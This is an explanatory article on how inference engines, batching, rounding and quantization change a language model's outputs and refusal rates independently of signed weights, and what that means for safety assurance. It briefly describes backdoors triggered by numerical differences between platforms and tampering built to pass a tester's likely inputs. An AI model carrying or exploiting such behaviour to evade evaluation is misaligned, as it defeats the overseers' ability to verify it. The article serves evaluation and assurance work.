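# The inference software stack and AI safety assurance

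## The software between a model's weights and its answers

A large language model is a mathematical function that continues text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the continuations are useful, and then save the weights as a set of files. Other software has to load these files, format the user's question, do the arithmetic and pick the reply one piece at a time. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", and the inference stack is all the software between the weights and the delivered answer.

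The inference engine is at the centre of the stack. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) defines it as standalone software that can load a transformer-based model and generate completions. (The transformer is the design that nearly all current language models share.) The paper counts 200 engines available in January 2026. Of these, 121 are libraries that people run on their own machines, 51 are managed platforms that customers reach over the internet, and 28 are routers, which pass each request to another provider. All 51 managed platforms are proprietary, so customers cannot read the code that produces their answers. Another 44 engines, almost all self-hosted, had gone six months without a change to their main code. The survey included only software that supports open-weight or local models, so the count excludes private engines that serve only closed commercial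 models.

A single engine also runs in many ways. vLLM, one of the most widely used engines, serves hundreds of models on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Intel, according to PyTorch's *vLLM* page. An execution path is one complete combination of engine, kernels, number format, batch and hardware (each discussed below), and the same weight files can run through many such paths.

### The path of one request

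Suppose someone types "What's the weather like in San Francisco?" into an assistant that can call a weather service, an example from *Tool Calling* in the documentation for the vLLM engine. The application sends the server a list of messages, a description of the weather tool and a few settings. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces what happens next through vLLM's code as of August 2025. Other engines differ in detail but have much the same parts.

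The chat template comes first. A language model reads one sequence and continues it, and has no separate channel for "the user" or "the assistant". The template, a small program that usually ships with the model, turns the list of messages into a single string, with special markers that show where each speaker's words begin. The markers differ between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company behind a widely used model library, compares two chat models built on the same base model. Each needs its own markers and performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. The template can also add a marker at the end that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, some models continue the user's message instead of answering. For the weather question, vLLM also puts the tool's description into the prompt.

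The tokenizer converts that string into a list of integers. Each integer stands for a token, which is a word, a fragment of a word or a special marker from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The conversion is deterministic, but errors can occur when the template's output is passed to the tokenizer. Some tokenizers add a start-of-text marker, and if the template has already added one, the model receives two, which hurts its performance, according to Hugging Face.

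The request now joins a queue with other users' requests. At every step, the scheduler selects a batch of requests to run, giving priority to those already being answered. vLLM joins the batch into one sequence and uses position numbers and masks to prevent tokens in one request from attending to tokens in another. After any step, new requests can enter the batch and finished ones leave, which is called continuous batching. The San Francisco question is therefore computed together with whatever other users are asking at that moment.

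The engine then runs the batch through the model, a step called the forward pass. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sends the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention operation, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network. Both work mainly by multiplying embeddings by matrices of weights (Pan and Li, 2025, *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*). A kernel is a program that carries out a single operation of this kind on a GPU, the parallel chip that does most AI arithmetic. A compiler translates the model's code into kernels, often merging several operations into one to save time. vLLM can call a compiler when it loads a model. By default, it also records the whole sequence of GPU work for common batch sizes and replays the recording later.

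Attention needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. These do not change once the engine has computed them, so it stores them in the key-value cache. On the first pass, called prefill, the engine processes the entire prompt and fills the cache. On each later pass, called decode, it processes only the newest token and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache. vLLM stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses blocks between requests that begin with the same text, such as when thousands of users share one set of standing instructions. It finds the reusable blocks by hashing their tokens. Because of this reuse, the answer to one request can depend on numbers that the engine computed for another.

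What leaves the last layer is one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The sampler turns these scores into a choice. It first converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. With three tokens whose logits are 3, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the leading token a probability of 71%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises that to 88%, and raising T to 2 cuts it to 55%. The sampler then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Under top-k sampling, it draws only from the k highest-scoring tokens. Under greedy decoding, which engineers also call temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest logit. An application can also restrict the sampler to a grammar, such as valid JSON. The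 engine then sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity.

The engine appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds of choosing, each dependent on all the earlier choices. Some engines use a draft that takes little compute to settle several tokens in one pass, but each token still depends on the earlier ones. A single different token near the start can change the entire rest of the reply. After each round, vLLM converts the new token to text and stops if it has reached a length limit, a special end token, or a string that the application has named. In the last case, it cuts the text off at that string.

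The output parser runs last. According to vLLM's interface documentation, it splits the model's output into reasoning, content and tool calls. For the weather question, the model writes text that names the weather function and gives a location, and the parser has to recognise this text and pass it to the application as a call to execute. Models write such calls in different formats. vLLM's documentation lists parsers for more than twenty model families, and the operator picks one when starting the server. In automatic mode, the model's output is unconstrained, and the arguments the parser extracts may be malformed. If the parser does not match the model, a correct tool call could reach the user as stray text or not be executed.

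### Number formats

Computers store each weight and intermediate result in a limited number of bits. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with exponent bits that set the scale and fraction bits that set how many significant digits it keeps. Using fewer bits saves memory and time but makes rounding coarser. The rounding errors below for FP16, BF16 and FP8 follow Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*.

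| Format | Total bits | What the bits hold | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 fraction | about 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 fraction | about 0.05% |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 fraction | about 0.4% |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 8 | 1 sign, 4 exponent, 3 fraction | about 6% |
| INT4 | 4 | one of 16 whole numbers, which the engine multiplies by a stored scale | depends on the scale |

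BF16 can represent 1 and roughly 1.008 but nothing in between. It has the same range as FP32, whereas FP16 is more precise than BF16 but overflows above about 65,000. Quantization converts a model to a format with fewer bits. It can happen before publication, which produces new weight files, or inside the engine after loading, which leaves the files unchanged.

### What a matching hash proves

People usually identify a model by its weight files, and a file by its hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015), the US government's specification, describes digests as a way to detect whether a message has changed since somebody computed its digest. A digital signature also identifies the signer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing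 (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher lists the digests of all the files in a package, which can include configuration and tokenizer files as well as weights, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can then recompute the digests and check the signature with the matching public key.

If everything matches, the bytes on the disk are the ones the key holder signed, which rules out a hosting site or a network intruder swapping the files on the way. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that this guarantee covers only the time between signing and checking, and advises users to verify immediately before loading the model from disk into memory. The paper also states that signing does not in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

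The check also doesn't constrain what the engine does with the files after reading them. For example, the chat template often sits in a tokenizer configuration file that a signature can cover, but vLLM has a start-up option that substitutes another template, and its documentation for Llama 3.1 uses that option in the standard instructions. The signed template would pass verification but never be used. Similarly, Wu and Xu tested an FP8 version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by rounding the ordinary weights after loading, which a check of the original files would not have detected. These schemes also don't sign the model's answers. Sharif lists this among the gaps in current practice in an individual proposal to the internet standards body IETF, which says that Sigstore, a common signing system, covers model files at rest but not the outputs of inference.

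### The deployed model as a function of two things

Researchers usually write a language model's behaviour as a function of its weights θ and the input x. Wu and Xu object that this notation hides the program that does the computing, and they add it as a further index, K. (They call K a "kernel", a much wider use of the word than the ordinary one.) With K standing for the execution path, the deployed model is

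next-token probabilities = F(θ, K, x)

A hash identifies θ but not K. It doesn't identify x either, because x is the list of tokens that the template and tokenizer produce from the user's words. The sampler and parser then process F's output.

A safety evaluator measures the model on one execution path, perhaps a research library handling one prompt at a time, while users get their answers from another, perhaps a busy server with 8-bit weights. How far can the model's behaviour differ between the two while the weights pass every check, and what evidence could show that the difference does not matter for safety? On capability tests, the difference can be large. Pape and colleagues saw one model's benchmark score differ by 16.6 percentage points between engines.

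### Error, drift and tampering

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because a mistake makes the software do something its developers or operators did not intend. For example, the software may add the start marker twice, or a kernel may compute the wrong product for certain input sizes. Developers or operators can repair such faults once they find them.

Numerical drift can occur even when the software has no bugs. Floating-point addition gives slightly different totals when the order of the terms changes, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in different orders return slightly different logits. Under greedy decoding, this drift usually doesn't affect the output. It changes the chosen token only when the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, is small enough for the drift to close.

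Tampering is a deliberate change, by an outsider or an insider, to make the system behave differently from how its users expect. An attacker can also exploit the other two causes. For example, Pape and colleagues cite security studies in which numerical differences between platforms activate a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker has built into the model.

A person looking at one altered answer generally cannot tell whether an error, drift or tampering produced it, and identifying each cause requires different evidence. Ordinary tests on the running service will expose an error if they happen to exercise the faulty part. Detecting drift requires statistics gathered over many prompts, especially those with small margins. Good test results are weaker evidence against tampering, because an attacker can leave behaviour unchanged on the inputs a tester is likely to try. Independent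 evidence of which software actually ran is therefore much more valuable for detecting tampering.

The general term for such evidence is assurance. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary, one definition of *security assurance* is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Another lists protection against unintentional errors and resistance to intentional bypass as separate requirements. For AI, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. In both cases the claim is about a system, which for a chatbot means the service people use, including its whole software stack.

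A company might claim that its chat service refuses 95% of the harmful requests in some test set. A published evaluation and a valid signature on the weights together show that these weights reached 95% on at least one execution path. Applying that figure to the service also requires evidence that its template, number format, kernels and sampler match those used in the evaluation, or that any differences have little effect on the refusal rate.

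## How rounding and batching change a model's answer

Numerical drift starts with rounding, which makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of its terms.

Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. If a program adds 256 + 1, the exact answer, 257, is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 has the same result, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets the correct answer, 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

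Most modern kernels limit rounding error by keeping running totals in FP32 and rounding to BF16 only when they store a result. The totals still differ slightly, and sometimes the difference makes a total round to a different BF16 value. Each layer computes with the rounded results of the layer before it, so a difference in one early sum can spread to every logit.

### How other people's requests change the order

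A language model server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return exactly the same outputs both times. Engineers often blame unrepeatable answers on the GPU's many cores, which work in parallel. If each core adds its result to a shared total when it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core is fastest. Horace He rejected this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. The forward pass of a language model usually contains no operation that works this way. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

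The batch size changes from moment to moment. Each number in a matrix multiplication's output is a long sum. In a large batch there are enough sums to keep all the cores busy, so the kernel gives each core whole sums. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they add the terms in different orders. Some kernels also switch to different hardware instructions for small batches, and these have their own internal order of addition.

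In attention, the order of addition can also depend on how the engine has divided up a single request. Thinking Machines describes a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32. If 80 tokens are already in the key-value cache and 48 are new, a kernel that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. With an empty cache, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks. The sums therefore come out differently depending on whether the engine had some of the prompt in its cache.

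The server's load determines the batch size, and the batch size determines the order of addition. The same question can therefore get a different answer at a busy time, even at temperature zero, and the user can't see or control any of this. Servers that run on ordinary processors or Google's AI chips have the same problem.

To measure the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When He replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were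 identical. (These kernels are slower, and a later section covers their cost.)

### How far drift can move the next token

Wu and Xu proved limits on what drift can do to a single token. Suppose two execution paths give token v the logits z(v) and z′(v), and write ε(v) = z′(v) − z(v) for the difference. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so what matters is how unevenly the logits move:

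span = largest ε(v) − smallest ε(v)

The first limit concerns probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of tokens. At temperature T,

total variation ≤ tanh(span / 4T)

For small spans this is close to span / 4T. So the chance of any outcome that depends only on this token, such as the reply opening with "Sorry", can differ between the paths by at most this amount.

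The second limit is that, under greedy decoding, the chosen token cannot change if the span is smaller than the margin. The leading token starts ahead of every other token by at least the margin, and drift can reduce each of these leads by at most the span.

Suppose the margin is 0.20, the span is 0.30 and the temperature is 1. The total variation is then at most tanh(0.075), or about 7.5 percentage points. Greedy decoding may choose a different token because the span exceeds the margin. With a margin of 0.40, this drift could not change the choice. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 5.00 and 4.80. If drift lowers the first by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15, they end at 4.85 and 4.95, and the second token is chosen instead. If the shifts are reversed, the first token gets further ahead. If the largest shifts fall on unlikely tokens, the choice probably stays the same.

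When the rival token becomes more likely than the leader, the effect depends heavily on the sampler. If these are the only two plausible tokens, the original leader's probability drops from 55% to 47.5%. A service that samples at temperature 1 would pick that token slightly less often, whereas one that uses greedy decoding would go from always picking it to never picking it.

Both limits apply to one token at a time. In a long reply, drift gets a new opportunity at every token.

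### How large the drift is in practice

Wu and Xu tested these limits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They ran the model on nine execution paths and recorded the logits for the first token of each answer. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. The middle column gives the largest change in any logit on each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Unfused attention stores an intermediate array of numbers between two steps, while fused attention does both steps in one kernel.

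| What changed | Average largest logit change | Prompts with a new greedy token |
|---|---|---|
| Format: FP32 to FP16 | 0.033 | 3 of 500 (0.6%) |
| Format: FP32 to BF16 | 0.26 | 9 of 500 (1.8%) |
| Format: BF16 to FP8 weights | 0.99 | 18 of 500 (3.6%) |
| Engine: Hugging Face to vLLM, both BF16 | 0.28 | 5 of 500 (1.0%) |
| Batch size: 1 to 50, vLLM in BF16 | 0.28 | 5 of 500 (1.0%) |
| Attention: unfused to fused, in FP32 | 0.00006 | 0 of 500 |
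| Attention: unfused to fused, in BF16 | 2.08 | 40 of 500 (8.0%) |

BF16 moved the logits about eight times as much as FP16, which matches the ratio of their rounding errors. Changing the engine or the batch size affected the logits about as much as going from FP32 to BF16. The largest effect came from the choice between fused and unfused attention, which an evaluator might easily overlook. Unfused attention rounds its intermediate table to BF16, while fused attention keeps those values in FP32. The choice hardly matters in FP32, but in BF16 it changed more first tokens than the switch to 8-bit weights did.

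Each of the nine paths reproduced its own logits exactly when Wu and Xu reran the first 25 prompts. This fits He's diagnosis that the arithmetic is repeatable as long as the batch stays the same.

The total-variation limit held in all 7,000 comparisons. On average, the shift in probability was about 7% of the maximum that the largest logit change would have allowed. The token whose logit changes most is rarely one that the model was likely to pick.

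The changes were concentrated on prompts where the model was nearly undecided. The median margin was 2.31, and 39 of the 500 prompts had a margin below 0.25. Excluding unfused attention, every greedy change on the FP16 and BF16 paths fell on one of those 39 prompts, and between 8% and 23% of their answers changed, depending on the path. FP8 weights also changed the answers to some prompts with margins of up to 1, but to none of the 376 with larger margins. A test that reports only the overall average would show a change rate of 1% or 2%, even though the rate is ten times higher for the small group of nearly undecided prompts.

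Wu and Xu studied one model on one type of GPU, using short prompts with a median of 40 tokens. Their FP8 path also did its arithmetic in BF16. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues tested four models from different developers on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei chip. They ran each test question 50 times, batched with different sets of other questions. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The results were similar across all four models, all four chips, and versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion weights.

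Their explanation is the softmax function. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but at temperature 1 a small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by roughly p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 50% and only 0.01δ when p is 99%. If this holds generally, drift changes different models' logits by similar amounts, but the models differ in how often no token is close to certain and in how long their answers are.

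### Long answers

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Suppose, for illustration, that drift had a one in 1,000 chance of changing each token independently. A 300-token reply would then have a 26% chance of containing at least one change, and a 10,000-token reply would almost certainly contain one.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on mathematics and programming benchmarks in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights with greedy decoding on twelve hardware set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, more than 90% of its answers diverged between at least two set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

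Many of these differences were harmless rewordings. The model's accuracy on MATH500 had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the twelve set-ups. On AIME 2024, which is harder, the standard deviation was 9 points in BF16, 6 in FP16 and zero in FP32. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three of them. Answer length also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem on AIME. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning, the BF16 standard deviations on AIME were 1.7 points for accuracy and 211 tokens for length.

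Yuan and colleagues also looked at where answers split. In one example, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9%. On another set-up, the two words were within 0.01 percentage points of each other, with "have" more likely. Such near-ties were common in the reasoning models.

Scores still vary between set-ups when answers are sampled randomly, but averaging over more answers reduces the variation. When the same reasoning model answered each AIME problem 16 times at a temperature of 0.7, its average BF16 score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points.

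There is no simple rule about which batch sizes are safest. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues saw more with larger ones. The experiments aren't directly comparable because Yuan's team changed the hardware set-up, while Fu's changed the other questions in the batch.

### Whether the drift changes refusals

None of these experiments tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Changing a token early in a reply could matter a lot, because a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. But the change might also affect only how the refusal is worded.

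In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, independent researcher Kadadekar (2026) gave the same prompts to the same models under different batch conditions at temperature zero, and counted how often the label of the answer changed, for example from refusal to compliance. The safety prompts were harmful instructions, jailbreak attempts and questions that test for social bias. Kadadekar also used capability prompts, which tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, to check whether changes in refusals only reflected a general instability in the models' answers.

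The first experiment covered three small models with 1 to 3 billion weights each and produced 31,410 scored answers. Under automated scoring, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. This looked like evidence that batching affects safety more than other behaviour. A repeat on a selected subset of prompts gave 1.68% and 0.42%, a similar ratio.

Kadadekar then read 63 of the candidate changes by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as a refusal that the scorer misclassified because the model had worded it differently. With this correction, the rate falls to about 0.16%, or about one case in 600. The review also undermines the comparison with capability prompts, because such errors inflate the count of changes on safety prompts in particular.

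A larger experiment with 15 models and 127,224 records found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels; they changed 0.94 times as often. More safety labels changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). Depending on the model, safety labels changed in 0% to 2.39% of cases. The type of alignment training did not predict a model's rate, although with only 15 models the test could have missed a moderate effect. The best predictor was how often batching changed a model's output at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label can't change unless the text does, but operators can still use output changes as an easy way to find models that need closer testing.

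Kadadekar also tested whether the content of the other requests in the batch matters. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the experiment could only have detected one of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate from the first experiment. Kadadekar could also confirm for only 22% of cases that the engine had processed the requests together. Of the 31 labels that became either safer or less safe, 28 became less safe. This imbalance conflicts with the 15-model result and deserves a larger test, since 31 cases are too few to resolve the conflict.

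In the last experiment, Kadadekar looked for the cause by rerunning 55 cases from the first experiment whose scores had changed. Each was run on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, once with standard vLLM and once with its batch-invariant kernels. The labels changed again in 22 cases (40%) with the standard kernels and in none with the batch-invariant ones. This can't be a scoring error, because the text itself changed in 25 cases with the standard kernels and in none with the batch-invariant ones. So on this hardware and this version of vLLM, the order of addition does seem to have caused the changes. The 40% rate doesn't measure how often ordinary prompts change, because Kadadekar picked these cases for being unstable.

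If accurate, an effect of 0.16% is too small to matter for most published refusal rates. If a model refuses 95% of 1,000 test prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives that figure a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out. But there are good reasons not to generalise too far. One person did the manual review and nobody checked the judgements, and the 15-model experiment relied on the kind of automated scoring that the review had found unreliable. The models in the first and last experiments were tiny by current standards. Kadadekar did not test very large models, clusters that split a model across many GPUs, or random sampling.

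Long reasoning is probably the most important gap in the evidence. Yuan and colleagues saw most long answers diverge in BF16, and a model that reasons for thousands of tokens about whether to help has many more points at which its decision could change than one that refuses in its first sentence. The evidence so far suggests that batching is a minor safety problem for small models that answer directly, but it leaves the question open for large reasoning models. Kadadekar adds that quantization had much larger effects than batching in related tests on the same software, and recommends that operators check quantization first.

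### Training on samples from another execution path

In reinforcement learning, drift can also affect the weights. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes a lot of computing time, so developers usually do it with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and calculate the adjustments with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but they use different kernels, orders of addition and number formats, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so they assign different probabilities to the same token.

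The standard method assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. To check this for a token y, one can compute the importance ratio:

w(y) = probability of y in the training software / probability of y in the inference engine

If the two programs agreed, the ratio would always be 1. When Wu and Xu sampled tokens with vLLM in BF16 and scored them in FP32, the ratio differed from 1 by more than 5% for 11.5% of tokens. With FP8 weights, it differed by more than 5% for 35% of tokens and by more than 20% for 11%. PPO, a popular training method, excludes a token from the update once its ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction of the update, and 20% is a typical limit. The mismatch can push a token's ratio past this limit before training has changed any weights. In a simplified calculation, Wu and Xu found that the mismatch biased the training signal by about 3% with BF16 and 11%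 with FP8 weights. They did not do full training runs.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learling via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match those of the training software to the last bit. The paper compares training the same model on answers from VeXact and on answers from vLLM, so any difference between the runs would come from the mismatch between vLLM and the training software. In one run the average mismatch per token was small, but for a few extreme tokens the two programs' probabilities differed by a factor of almost 2.7.

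Training a model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems with vLLM went well at first but deteriorated after step 280, and the model's score on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, the score kept improving and reached 0.53. The team also trained a smaller model with a method related to PPO. This method needs the old probabilities, which are usually either reported by the engine or recalculated by the training software, and the team tried both. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 using the reported probabilities and eventually to almost zero using the recalculated ones.

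One reason is that the training software improves the model using its own arithmetic, and some of the improvement is lost when a different engine writes the answers. In the first ten steps of a test run with vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities rose when the reward should have lowered them, or the reverse, compared with none in the same steps with VeXact.

A collapse like this is easy to see, and a developer would presumably discard the run, but milder damage might go unnoticed. In the run that ended near zero, a standard measure of how far the model had moved stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. Any changes the mismatch makes to the weights remain in the files that the developer later hashes and signs. All these runs trained models on mathematics, so they don't show whether the mismatch can also weaken refusals or other safety behaviour.

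Developers can often correct for the mismatch without removing it. In a separate experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through an uncorrected run. Training was smooth both when the researchers multiplied each token's contribution by its importance ratio and when they made the two programs match exactly.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) argue in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the right correction depends on the source of the mismatch. One source is numerical discrepancy, which stays roughly constant during training. The other is lag, which arises when the engine keeps using old weights while the training software updates them, and which grows with every update. They trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on number puzzles for 40 steps. The model solved 46.5% of the test puzzles when the engine ran in BF16 and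 always had the current weights, and 26.4% when the engine ran in FP8 with no correction. Score centering, which subtracts the average effect of the mismatch at each token, raised the FP8 result to 46.5%. When the engine used outdated weights in BF16, score centering alone reached only 12.2%, while combining it with importance ratios reached 32%.

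## What quantization does to safety behaviour

Quantization can affect behaviour much more than batching does, because it changes the numbers in nearly every large matrix of the model, while batching changes only the order in which a kernel adds numbers. Developers still quantize models because a 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit original and is usually almost as capable. Anyone can make such a copy with a single command, and people often assume without checking that it still refuses what the original refused.

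### Rounding weights to a grid

The simplest method chooses a scale s for a small group of weights, divides each weight w by it, and rounds the result to a whole number q:

q = round(w / s)

The file stores an integer q for each weight w and a shared scale s, and the engine uses s × q in place of w. For example, the weights might be 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04. A signed 4-bit integer can hold −8 to 7, so a scale of 0.70 / 7 = 0.1 maps the largest weight to 7. The weights round to the integers 7, 3, −1 and 0, and the engine computes with 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. The largest error here is 0.04, and with this scale no error can exceed 0.05.

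One large weight makes the grid coarser for the whole group. If the group also contained 2.1, the scale would have to be 0.3. Then 0.70 would become 0.6, and the two smallest weights would become zero. Quantizers limit this effect by using small groups. The default 4-bit format of mlx-lm, a library for running models on Apple chips, uses groups of 64. Each group also stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, so the format takes 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight.

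This method, round-to-nearest, minimizes the change to each weight. But a layer multiplies its weights by inputs, so an error in a weight matters more if its input is large. Suppose the four weights above multiply the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 10. The correct total is 1.29, but the rounded weights give 0.9. Nearly all of the error comes from the smallest weight.

GPTQ and AWQ, two popular alternatives, are designed to preserve the layer's output instead. Both run calibration text through the model to measure each layer's usual inputs. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence, and after each step it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far. AWQ identifies inputs that tend to be large and scales up the weights that multiply them before rounding. In the example, it could double 0.04 to 0.08 and halve the input to 5. The weight now rounds to 0.1 and contributes 0.5, which is much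 closer to the correct 0.4 than zero is.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an engine that many people use on laptops. It supports a range of quantization schemes, such as Q4_K_M, that use more bits for the parts of a model that their designers consider sensitive. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) examined one GGUF quantized copy labelled "2-bit" and found that it used 2.14 bits per feed-forward weight, 3.55 per attention weight and 4.53 per output-layer weight.

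None of these methods checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Ferrara points out that quantizers allocate precision using data about capability, so they are not designed to protect the weights that prevent biased answers. The same reasoning applies to refusals.

The labels on builds are also a poor guide to their compression. Ferrara divided the size of the stored weights by their number and found that a "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B had 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" build had 2.8. Across the builds in the paper's first version, the labels overstated compression by 11% to 40%. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an article for a general audience, Ferrara (2026) mistakenly wrote that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. In the paper, that range is how many times smaller the builds are than their 16-bit originals.

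### An audit that found large losses

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models, with between 1 billion and about 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format, six of which served as reference versions. It ran the same quality and safety tests on every combination. The quality tests scored how coherent the replies were and how closely they matched reference texts.

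In nine combinations, quality stayed within 2 points of the reference or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Kadadekar calls these "hidden-danger" cases, because a team that checked quality first would probably have approved them.

| Format | Combinations tested | Hidden-danger cases | Largest change in refusal rate, scored by an AI judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
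| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The worst case was the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points on Kadadekar's direct refusal measure, while its similarity to the reference texts rose by 8.5. The AI judge recorded no change above 51 points for any GPTQ build, so the size of the collapse depends on the scorer. But the collapse itself is hard to dismiss, because a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers, agreed with the first on 90% of them and left all nine classifications unchanged.

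### Why a changed answer proves little

Other audits have found much smaller effects, and some have found that models refuse more after quantization. Knowing how much labels change when nothing important has happened helps in judging which results to believe.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 8-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with the original models. The 8-bit builds gave ordinary text almost exactly the same probabilities as the originals. Kaya then gave each build 562 harmful requests, along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to test whether the model would continue it. Even with greedy decoding, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the replies, respectively, matched the original model's word for word. An AI judge's verdict changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts.

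As with batching, tiny changes in the logits flipped replies that were close to the boundary between complying and refusing. But the verdicts changed about equally often in both directions, so the rate of harmful replies moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none of which was statistically significant. Collecting only the prompts that the original refused and the 8-bit build answered would have produced dozens of examples that misleadingly suggested quantization weakened refusals.

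A paired comparison avoids this error. The evaluator runs the same prompts through both builds, ignores prompts whose responses get the same label, and counts the changes in each direction. If quantization has no overall effect, a label is equally likely to change in either direction. Repeating the comparison with an 8-bit build, where no effect is expected, provides a null. It shows how many labels change when the models are nearly identical, and whether the test itself is biased in one direction.

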